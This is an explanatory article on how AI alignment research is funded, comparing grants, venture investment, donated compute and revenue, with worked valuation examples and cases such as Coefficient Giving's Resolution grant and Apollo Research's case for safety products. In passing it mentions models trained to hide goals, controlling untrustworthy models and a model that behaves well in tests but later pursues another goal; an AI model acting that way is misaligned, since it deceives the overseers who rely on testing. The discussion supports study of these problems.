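# Funding AI alignment research through venture investment and donated compute

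## Who pays for alignment research, and in what form

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. A project might train a language model to hide a goal and then test whether an inspection method uncovers it, or study whether people can use a weak model to control a stronger one. Many alignment researchers work at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work in universities, nonprofit institutes and young companies. Charitable funders long paid for most of the research outside the frontier companies. Venture investors now pay for some of it in return for shares, and cloud providers and AI companies give researchers computing time and access to models.

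The main costs are salaries, computing time and access to strong models. Outside organisations compete for staff with companies that pay far more than universities do. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, put the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at between $80,000 and $124,000, and noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These figures don't cover alignment researchers, but nonprofits that want to hire them face the same competition.

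Computing costs vary widely between experiments. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the cost at roughly $18,000 of compute for 800 cumulative hours, or a little over $22 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, against 23% for two human researchers who spent a week on it. A small institute could afford that once but not every week, and research that involves training large models costs far more.

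Access to models is harder to value in money. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internals, because its developer publishes the parameters. The strongest models are closed, and outsiders can study them only as far as their owners allow. Hashim suspects that access draws outside experts into the companies even more than pay does.

### Four forms of support

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose, without taking ownership or expecting repayment. The funder gets whatever good the research does and some influence over the field. The researcher must spend the money on the stated purpose and usually report on the work. Because grants run out, grantees have a reason to keep their funder's approval. Larger nonprofits reduce that dependence by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30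 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from a group that includes Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, hoping to sell them later at a large profit. If a fund pays $10 million for a fifth of a company, the whole company is valued at $50 million. For the fund to make ten times its money, a buyer or the stock market must eventually value the company at $500 million, or more if later investors shrink the fund's share. Most young companies never get near such a price, so funds look for the few that might. The founders owe no repayment if the company fails, but they give up part of the ownership and usually some control, since investors often take seats on the board and directors have legal duties to shareholders.

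Some arrangements ease the pressure on venture-funded alignment companies to prioritize profit. A mission-driven investor picks companies partly for their effect on AI safety and may accept a lower return. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A company can also create a mission seat, a board seat for a director who is independent of the investors and may put the mission first. People disagree about how well these arrangements hold up under commercial pressure.

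Donated compute means computing resources that a company gives away or sells at a discount. It can take the form of cloud credits, which are a prepaid balance for one provider's services, time on a shared cluster of machines, or free tokens for using an AI company's models. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, and that companies bill for. The donation costs the donor less than its face value, because the face value includes the provider's profit margin and the work may run on machines that would otherwise be idle. The donor also gains users who know its platform, some goodwill and, if the research is on its own models, findings it can use. The researcher gives up no shares and often owes no formal deliverable, but must accept the provider's terms of use and may find it awkward to switch providers when the credits end.

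Revenue comes from customers who buy products or services, such as tests of a model before release or software that monitors AI agents. The researcher owes the customer delivery, and often confidentiality. Revenue brings no new owner, but it steers work toward problems that somebody will pay to solve now, and the likeliest buyers are AI companies and the businesses that deploy their models. Few of the newest research companies support themselves with revenue. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, describes 29 "neolabs", research companies that well-known AI scientists and others founded over two years. Together they raised $23 billion, but fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

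### How large each source is

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest grantmaker in alignment research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, though according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) it changed its name to mark a shift toward working with many donors. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

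Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A single grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution under Geoffrey Irving, nearly matched the 2024 total. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

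These totals overstate what goes to alignment research itself, because they include security work and training programmes. They also don't fully show how much the largest grantees have come to resemble well-funded companies. Coefficient Giving encourages these grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets and for salaries that can compete for top talent. It says its grantmaking is limited by the time its staff have to assess proposals.

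Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe AI system more capable than people. Singh reports that the company raised $1 billion in one venture round within four months of its launch. That is about six times what Coefficient Giving committed to alignment research in 2024. The comparison overstates investors' support for alignment, since the company must also pay for making AI more capable, and nobody outside it knows how it divides the money.

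Public funding is smaller. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies, investors and charities, has over £27 million and makes grants of up to £1 million, occasionally more. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The fund publishes one total without separating cash from computing time, and donations of compute are generally reported just as vaguely. When a donor does announce a figure, it is normally the retail value of the credits, which is a poor guide to what they cost the donor and only a partial guide to how useful they are to the researcher.

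Frontier companies' internal spending on alignment is the most important number for comparison and the hardest to find. None appears to publish it in dollars. Anthropic has come closest. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report, among other things, how they divide their computing power. According to Soni's Reuters report on that release, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted as capability work anything that served safety and capability equally.

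Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the AI industry and is itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. Six per cent of that is about $250 million, roughly 70% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If research compute kept pace, 6% of the 2026 figure would be near $1 billion, level with everything Coefficient Giving expected to commit. These calculations rely on one week's share and an assumed growth rate. They also leave out salaries, and "safety" is a wider category than alignment. Still, they suggest that a single company may now spend as much on safety computing as the largest grantmaker gives to the entire outside field.

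Staff counts are a second, cruder measure. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the count was too low, but none supplied a better one. The count is already out of date for at least one company. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that around the start of December 2026 the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

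Figures for safety spending can include running safeguards, which is not research. For example, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 20% of extra computing that OpenAI attributes to its new monitoring. Companies may also fail to deliver the resources they pledge. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new alignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the pledge and that managers turned down the team's requests for more capacity, which held back its more ambitious projects.

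All of these sums are small compared with the industry's total spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving's total for its record year was about a fiftieth of that $50 billion.

### How the mix came about

Before 2021, the field of alignment research outside AI companies was tiny and relied on donations. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, made small grants to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy made the larger grants.

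Investors began funding alignment research through Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 as an "AI safety and research company" and which raised private capital from the start. It soon became a frontier AI company, making it a test case for how investment affects a safety mission. Conjecture, a London start-up that raised money from investors specifically for alignment research, followed in 2022. That year the FTX Future Fund, a large new philanthropic grantmaker, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it. Later investor-backed companies include Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models and sells tools based on what it learns.

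By 2026, governments, charities, venture firms and AI companies were paying into the same pooled fund. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors at an expected valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. It raised another $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on November 19, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Coefficient Giving was preparing its grantees for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, but said it could not tell how much would come or when.

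### What people disagree about

There are three competing views on how to pay for alignment research outside the frontier companies. Supporters of venture investment think companies can raise more money, hire better and get their methods into use faster than nonprofits can. Supporters of grants alone think research on whether AI is safe should not depend on anyone who expects to profit from AI. Those who take a middle position would keep grants as the base and add donated compute. They argue that outside researchers most lack computing time and model access, and that companies can supply both cheaply.

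Much of the disagreement concerns research independence, the ability to choose questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without the funder's consent. People dispute whether investors change what a company studies, and whether free compute from an AI company compromises the researchers who use it. In both cases the worry is more about agenda-setting, or influence over which questions researchers take up, than about falsified results. There is a similar dispute about grantmakers, since a field dominated by one funder may have its own independence problems. The last dispute is about additionality, the research that exists only because of a particular funding source. If a new company hires ten researchers who would otherwise have done similar work on grants, its investors have paid for alignment research but added almost none.

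## The case for venture investment

Whether venture money suits alignment research depends partly on what investors need in return, and that follows from how their funds work.

### How a venture round works

A venture fund is a pool of money that a small investment firm raises from backers such as pension funds and university endowments. The firm typically has ten years, with up to three years of extensions, to invest the pool and return the proceeds. Its partners collect their share of the profit only when they return money to the backers. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that the average firm looked at 200 companies a year and invested in four.

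In a venture round, founders and investors first agree on the pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. The law firm WilmerHale's *Financing Terms & Structures* explains that this valuation determines the share price and therefore how much of the company the investors will own. Suppose the founders hold 8 million shares and the parties agree on $32 million. Investors typically also include the option pool, the shares set aside for future staff, when calculating the share price. With a pool of 2 million shares, the price is $32 million divided by 10 million, or $3.20. A fund that invests $8 million gets 2.5 million new shares, a fifth of the new total of 12.5 million. The founders then own 64%, and the pool makes up the other 16%.

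About half the firms in the survey, and 63% of those that specialise in young companies, set a company's valuation from the amount they planned to invest and the share they hoped to own. Their average target share was 23%.

Very young companies often put off setting a share price by signing a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares at the next priced round, at a valuation no higher than an agreed cap. Someone who invests $100,000 with a cap of $10 million ends up with about 1% of the company, or more if the valuation at that round is below the cap.

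Investors also bargain over control, and their shares usually carry rights that the founders' shares lack. A liquidation preference lets them take their money back before anyone else receives anything. If the company in the example sold for only $10 million, the fund could take its $8 million first and leave $2 million for everyone else, although it owns a fifth of the shares. Other terms let investors buy into later rounds to keep their percentage, or make founders earn their shares over several years. Gompers and colleagues found that investors conceded little on any of these terms or on control of the board.

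The lead investor in a round usually takes a board seat, and the board can replace the chief executive. Earlier research cited in the survey found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they listed on the stock market. Investors are also involved between board meetings, and 60% of those surveyed dealt with their companies at least once a week.

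A company whose revenue doesn't cover its costs must raise more money within a year or two. Each round creates new shares, which reduces existing owners' percentage of the company. If a fund owns 20% and buys no more shares, and new investors buy a fifth of the company in each of three later rounds, the fund's stake will fall to 16%, then 12.8%, then about 10%.

The fund gets cash back only when someone buys its shares, through a sale of the company or a stock market listing. The average firm in the survey reported that 15% of its investments ended in listings, 53% in sales and 32% in failure. Several investors admitted that many of the sales were disguised failures.

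### Why funds look for very large outcomes

A $100 million fund that aims to return $300 million is slightly less ambitious than the average firm in the survey, which told its backers to expect 3.5 times their money. If the fund expects half of the $300 million to come from its best company, and still owns 10% when that company is sold, the price must be $1.5 billion. The fund's fees would push the figure higher.

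Funds expect so much from one company because most of the others return little. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that almost two thirds of financings over the previous decade lost money, and fewer than 4% returned ten times the investment or more. Investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues reported better results, with 24% of investments losing money and 9% returning more than ten times. But these results were self-reported, and the researchers thought the respondents were probably more successful than a random sample. The size of the biggest wins matters too. According to *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, investments that returned more than ten times averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost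 70 times in great ones.

Investors therefore judge a young company by how large it could become if things go well. A sale at $100 million might make the founders rich, but a 10% stake would bring the fund $10 million, a thirtieth of its target. To sell for $1.5 billion at ten times annual revenue, a company would need revenue of $150 million a year. If it earned that by testing models for five frontier AI companies, it would have to charge each $30 million a year.

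Venture funds need companies that could become big businesses, which rules out a lot of alignment work. A testing consultancy with twenty staff and loyal customers is too small, and so is the market for a tool that only alignment researchers want. An institute that gives its findings away has nothing to sell. Technical risk is much less of an obstacle, because funds expect most of their companies to fail and will back an unproven method if success would create a big business. However, a payoff in fifteen years comes too late, because the fund will have ended by then.

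In *Why $1B Exits are Dead* (George and Clark, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz's David George and his guest discuss the possibility that AI companies will become far more valuable than most investors expect. That would make $1.5 billion easier to reach, but an alignment company would also have to compete for money with AI companies that promise much more. High valuations also don't guarantee cash. In its review of the American market at the end of June, PitchBook-NVCA (2026) reported that few technology companies worth over $1 billion were preparing to list and that the gap between paper and realised gains had widened.

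### Investors who accept less

A mission-driven investor can accept a lower return. Suppose the same fund only wants its $100 million back and again expects half from its best company. With a 10% stake, it needs that company to sell for $500 million. That is a third of the original figure, but because the winners have to cover the losses, it is still more than most research groups could sell for. An investor who counts the research itself as part of the return can even accept a total loss. The investment then works much like a grant with a small chance of repayment.

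Some investors openly combine grants with venture investment. Mike McCormick, a former partner at a venture firm with more than $1 billion under management, founded Halcyon Futures. *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes his work since 2022 as making grants, investing and incubating new projects in AI security and resilience. On The Delphi Podcast, he discussed why Halcyon put the nonprofit first and the fund second.

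Geoff Ralston's fund is closer to the ordinary model. Ralston used to run Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and now invests in companies that work on alignment, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), AI security and compliance. Maginative's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* suggests that he wants both venture returns and benefits to society. A funding notice titled *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists the terms as $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, plus mentoring and introductions to leading venture firms.

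Those introductions point to a limit on what mission-driven investors can do. They tend to invest early and in small amounts, so a company that grows will probably raise its next round from ordinary funds, which need ordinary returns. The mission-driven funds may also have backers who want a profit. Fifth Era's *Meet Our AI Partners*, a newsletter for people who invest through the firm, lists Halcyon and Lionheart Ventures among eight AI funds the firm has committed money to.

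AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, recognised this problem in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. It wants investors whose time horizons match those of ambitious projects, and it has tried to build a community of them. It also proposes windfall trusts, in which founders would each hold a small amount of equity in one another's companies. Founders could then attempt projects that would probably fail, because they would still gain if another company succeeded.

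### AGI safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some alignment work can meet investors' requirements. He published it as Apollo was leaving its sponsoring charity to become a public benefit corporation. Hobbhahn uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that could automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more.

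He defines AGI safety products as "products that both meaningfully increase AGI safety and are profitable". Under his conditions, a product should directly speed up safety work, and do so more than it speeds up AI development in general. It should lead to safer use of AI agents, and there should be a clear reason to think it will still help with AGI-level systems. The most demanding condition is that improving the product for customers should also make frontier systems safer.

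Hobbhahn thinks several kinds of product could qualify, including tools for testing models, software that monitors and restrains AI agents, interpretability tools, automated attacks that search for weaknesses, and computer security for AI. He names companies including Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops safety standards and insurance.

His case depends on transfer: what a company learns by serving today's customers must help with more dangerous future systems. He expects some transfer because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current models, so good testing tools should need only modest changes. He also expects methods to carry over from one problem to another. For example, a company that sells a monitor to stop agents leaking private data could adapt it to detect agents pursuing hidden goals. Access controls that stop a dishonest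 employee could also stop a misaligned model.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that the argument fails without transfer, and that it should not convince anyone who thinks alignment depends on a theoretical breakthrough. Even for agent monitoring, where he expects strong transfer and broad demand, he says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

A commenter on his post raised a different worry. Monitors that make AI agents more reliable also make them more profitable to use, which could draw more money into building stronger models. Hobbhahn replied that this effect would be small next to the work of the hundreds of people at frontier companies who improve models full-time, and AE Studio gives a similar answer. That answer is convincing for one young company with a few customers, but weaker for the large industry that venture investors hope to create. If most businesses needed such products before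 they could trust AI agents, the products would noticeably speed up adoption.

### Revenue as a test of usefulness

Supporters of for-profit alignment work often say that customers show researchers whether their work is useful. Lysander Mawby, who is building an AI safety company, and Josh Landes write in *AI safety needs startups* (2026) that "revenue is a reality check." The article was published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. They argue that a nonprofit can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, whereas a company soon finds out whether anyone will pay. In a comment quoted in an April 2026 post titled *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, Dave Orr argues that nonprofits rarely get feedback because their funding cycles last a year, while customers respond at once.

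The same post quotes an objection from Kat Woods, a nonprofit founder. She argues that customers want to improve their own lives now and usually don't care whether a purchase makes the world better. Getting feedback faster doesn't help if it points in the wrong direction. Lukas Petersson, whose company sells AI safety evaluations, concedes part of this in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*. He says it is very hard to know whether you have "made something people want" because the worst problems lie in the future. AE Studio admits in a footnote that a company that relies on customers' opinions is grounded in society's perception of reality.

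The strength of the objection depends on the kind of failure. If an AI agent leaks customer records, the business that deployed it will notice and can judge whether a monitor would have caught the leak. If a model behaves well in tests and pursues another goal months later, the business may be happy with a monitor that misses the problem. Sales are therefore good evidence that a monitor is useful against leaks but poor evidence that it is useful against the second kind of failure, which is closer to what most worries alignment researchers.

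BlueDot Impact replies that research organisations drift too, toward prestigious publications and whatever pleases grantmakers, and that their failures are harder to see than a company's bankruptcy. That is a fair criticism of nonprofits, but it doesn't make revenue a better measure of reduced risk. Hobbhahn makes a stronger point, that selling a product can give a company real-world data it would otherwise struggle to get. A supplier that monitors thousands of agents will see failures that researchers may never produce in a laboratory. But to share those examples with other researchers, it would need to protect its customers' private code and documents, which the commenter who raised this issue thought far from trivial.

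### The comparison with cybersecurity

Most estimates of the future market for AI safety start from computer security. Hobbhahn notes that security accounts for about 5–10% of the IT market and suggests that safety could take a similar share of the AI market, which would become an enormous sum as AI takes over more of the economy. In late 2023, Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, compared AI with finance and cybersecurity in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* and guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending would go to risk and compliance. Petersson points to antivirus software, which became a big business once personal computers spread in the 1980s.

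Ordinary investors already pay to make AI agents secure. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, raised $64 million in June 2026, according to *The VCs betting founders need a village not blank check* (Garfinkle, 2026). The backers included Bain Capital Ventures and Lightspeed, two large venture firms, and the investment arms of Citi and Workday. But security against outside attackers is only one part of safety, so this example is a less reliable guide to whether investors would fund alignment research.

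A company that loses its customers' data pays for much of the damage itself, which gives it a reason to buy protection. But if a misaligned model caused a disaster, much of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor used it. BlueDot Impact opens its case by acknowledging that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", but argues that once companies can buy a safety product, governments can require them to use it. This is plausible, but the size of the market would then depend on legislators as well as on the quality of the products.

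AI safety also has to prepare for catastrophes before they happen, whereas the cybersecurity industry grew as breaches became common and expensive. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives examples of AI companies that acted only after harm was done. xAI restricted image generation by its Grok model after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people, and Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued it over teenagers' deaths. These cases show that legal and financial pressure works, but it may come too late to prevent a catastrophe that has no smaller precedents. Hobbhahn argues that the field therefore needs founders who understand extreme risks and will prepare for them early. Such founders would still have to find customers willing to pay early.

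Most businesses leave security to specialists, but the companies with the hardest alignment problems are the frontier AI companies, which have their own safety researchers and the best access to their own models. OpenAI, for example, runs its own monitoring. Outside suppliers can offer independence and the experience of working with several developers, but they have only a few developers to sell to. Petersson, who sells mainly to researchers at AI companies and in government, recommends charging more, since customers in a field with little competition have few alternatives. Charging more can support a good small company, but it is much less certain to bring in $150 million a year. Hobbhahn warns that suppliers may turn to ordinary businesses because the frontier companies are too small a market.

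He also treats the 5–10% figure as only one possibility. The share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be technically easy, or much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to companies using powerful AI.

If the market becomes that large, ordinary entrepreneurs might fill it without help from people who care about alignment, but mission-driven founders would still have reasons to enter early. Profitable gaps can stay open for years. BlueDot Impact gives the example of the payments company Stripe, which was founded only in 2010 although online payments had existed since the 1990s. With AI moving quickly, a product that arrives six months earlier could matter. Hobbhahn adds that the people who understand alignment best mostly work at nonprofits and frontier companies, so a purely commercial start-up would struggle to build good tools. These reasons weaken somewhat as commercial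 companies hire the same experts.

### Many investors, few grantmakers

A nonprofit that loses its main funder may not find another. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in its six months of operation before collapsing in 2022. BlueDot Impact says a company with a strong business case can go to another investor if its current one loses interest, and puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. Ho hoped that companies could grow without being limited by "donor generosity".

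BlueDot Impact compares one start-up's $180 million round with the yearly budgets of some of the largest safety grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has since nearly matched that round. But there are still many more venture firms than large alignment grantmakers, and a founder who can raise from any of those firms depends less on one funder's opinions.

The protection covers only work that investors want. Grantmakers may disagree about which research matters, so one might fund a proposal that another rejects. But ordinary venture funds all need very large outcomes, so they will probably all reject a researcher whose topic has no large market. AE Studio acknowledges a related risk, that investors will push founders toward the same fashionable ideas. It is optimistic that start-ups will spread into neglected areas instead, but treats this as an open question on which the case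 partly depends.

### Staff, computing and reinvested gains

Companies can also pay people with shares. Suppose an early employee receives options on 0.5% of the company after its first round. If the company then sold a fifth of itself in each of three later rounds, that stake would fall to about 0.26%. In a $1.5 billion sale, the options would be worth about $3.8 million, before tax and the cost of buying the shares. Nonprofits can't offer anything similar. Ho and Petersson both think that companies would attract different people, particularly engineers who would rather build products than write papers. But frontier AI companies offer shares too, and theirs look much more likely to be worth something. Equity helps a start-up outbid a nonprofit, but it may not be enough to draw staff from Anthropic.

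It also gives employees a personal interest in a high sale price. Hobbhahn warned in a 2023 comment on Ho's post that some investors join only for the product and some staff only want to ship it. By the time the founders want to change course, they may have surrounded themselves with people who don't want to.

Hobbhahn's later argument for companies relies more on computing power. As AI systems take over more of the work of testing and monitoring other AI systems, he expects safety organisations to be able to spend $10–100 million on automated work in 2026 or 2027. He says on his site that more computing power would allow, for example, more test scenarios, more synthetic data for training monitors and a wider search for successful attacks. He believes venture money arrives faster, on average, than philanthropic money, though he calls this a guess.

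In Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude, each agent-hour cost roughly $22, so $10 million would pay for about 450,000 hours of work at that rate. Few nonprofits could have spent that much usefully a few years ago. But a need for computing isn't in itself a reason to choose investors over grantmakers. Coefficient Giving also pays for computing, and an investor will fund a large experiment only if it gives the company something to sell. Hobbhahn would prefer that philanthropists support automated work that mainly produces research, and that private investors support work with a clear business case.

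BlueDot Impact also argues that "success compounds" because founders, early staff and investors who make money can put it back into safety. The founders in the earlier example held 64% after their first round and would hold about 33% after three more. At a sale price of $1.5 billion, their shares would be worth roughly $490 million, almost three times what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety and related work in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own money comes largely from a co-founder of Facebook, which shows that startup wealth can fund safety work.

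Most founders will never have that choice, because few investments return even ten times the money. Those who do may have to wait about a decade, and BlueDot Impact itself thinks it plausible that the world has less than a decade to prepare for transformative AI. Anthropic went public five years after its founding, and its employees and early investors may become important donors. But it got there by building frontier models, so its success is weak evidence of how much money a company that sells alignment tools could generate.

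### Research that does not suit a company

Hobbhahn argues for venture investment but says that much safety research should stay out of companies. He includes almost all theoretical work, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He thinks that two nonprofits known for theoretical work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, should probably not be for-profit ventures. He also includes most work on AI governance, which is hard to turn into a product. Investors who demanded a business case from these groups would force them to work on something else.

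Other research could make a modest profit without growing large enough for a venture fund. Hobbhahn suggests doing it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a division of a larger organisation that can afford to lose money on it. Given this and the returns a venture fund needs, ordinary venture investment suits a fairly narrow range of work that many customers will buy soon and that also helps with far more capable systems later.

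Even there, Hobbhahn worries about companies being "pulled sideways". A start-up might sell safety tests to AI companies, find that the same customers will pay more for tests of raw capability, and shift its staff to that work. Its founders could tell themselves that the extra income would fund more safety work later. Sometimes that would be true, and Hobbhahn admits that it is very hard to tell these cases from self-deception.

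He proposes that funders help researchers find out whether they have a product before choosing a legal form. A philanthropist or investor would pay for six months of exploration. If the research had a market, the team would set up a public benefit corporation and the funding would convert into shares. Otherwise the team would form a nonprofit and the money would become a donation. He names a few programmes that already come close to this. Changing legal form is harder for a team that has raised an ordinary venture round, because its investors already own shares and expect to sell them.

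## The case for funding by grants alone

Hobbhahn would leave theory, most governance research and much small-scale work to nonprofits. People who favour grants alone think investors would distort the rest of alignment research too, and that grantmakers interfere less because of how they choose projects and what they can demand afterwards.

### How a research grant works

Researchers can answer an open call for proposals or wait for a funder to approach them. Calls usually start with a short form. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked applicants for 300 words and said staff would try to reply within two weeks. Strong applicants then wrote a full proposal.

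Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grantees themselves, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. An investigator typically spends one to three months examining a group's plan, the likely obstacles and what the group would do with different sums. This takes about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then approve or reject the grant, often within two weeks. If they approve it, an affiliated or partner foundation does the legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve are paid. In 2024 the median wait for the money was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

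Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, reviewers consider whether a project has a plausible way of making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, whether the applicants have managed similar work before, and whether they show good judgement under uncertainty. They also weigh the budget and what could go wrong. None of the criteria concerns revenue or market size.

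A restricted grant pays for a particular project. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that the recipient must raise significant changes to its plan or budget with the staff member responsible, and must return any money it hasn't spent or committed by the end date unless Coefficient agrees to an extension. A general support grant lets an organisation set its own priorities. Coefficient sets a higher standard for requests for general support because they are broader and harder to assess, and it expects the organisation's plans to resemble work it has already done well.

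Funders can split a large grant into instalments, committing a base sum at the start and releasing the rest if the recipient meets agreed conditions, such as hiring enough staff. This limits the funder's loss if the project stalls. But if the second instalment depended on a successful experiment, the researchers would have a financial reason to call the experiment a success.

Coefficient supervises its grants lightly after paying them. It doesn't normally require formal written reports. The investigator asks for an update about every six months, by phone or through a form, and some small grants involve no check-ins. As the grant nears its end, staff investigate again, focusing on progress, and decide whether to renew it. Venture investors usually keep in much closer touch with their companies. A grantmaker has no shares and usually no board seat, so its main power over a research group is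 to refuse a renewal.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit only weeks old. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". In all of 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team made grants totaling more than $150 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

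*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported Resolution's launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small group that works on alignment theory. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

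Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to believe it will be safe. AI companies can test how a model behaves in situations they control. Resolution's researchers want to know when good behaviour in those tests will carry over to long tasks in the outside world.

One of their main approaches is scalable oversight, the search for ways that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The researchers hope to prove asymptotic guarantees for such methods, which would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training time and data.

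Another approach, singular learning theory, is a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The founders expect it to complement oversight methods. It might show when in training an intervention has the most effect, while oversight methods might show what behaviour to aim for. Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the work, including attempting proofs and running experiments.

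The grant has a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to outside alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on. Resolution will spend part of the rest on computing for automated reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. Coefficient is the only funder at first, but Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once its methods have shown some success.

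Under the published terms, the conditional $52 million gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly but not to report encouraging results. This matters because Resolution says it may find evidence that alignment is hard.

The grant was also fast, taking six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while Coefficient Giving says complex grants usually take four to six months. Hobbhahn guessed that venture money arrives faster than philanthropic money on average, and he may still be right, because few applicants can expect to be treated as Resolution was. In its AI governance call, Coefficient preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. Resolution was such an organisation, but well-known researchers were running it.

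### Research without a buyer

Resolution would probably struggle to find buyers for its theorems. The guarantees it wants exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Its researchers expect to prove results only under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. A developer that paid for such a theorem would still have no guarantee about its own model. The theorem might eventually change how every company trains models, but perhaps long after a venture fund needed its money back.

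Founders who look for a market run into the same difficulty. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* is by a founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research. The founder had wanted to build a company but found that, outside cybersecurity and model testing, few markets were both large enough for a business and close to important safety problems. The group had spent the previous two months moving towards nonprofit status.

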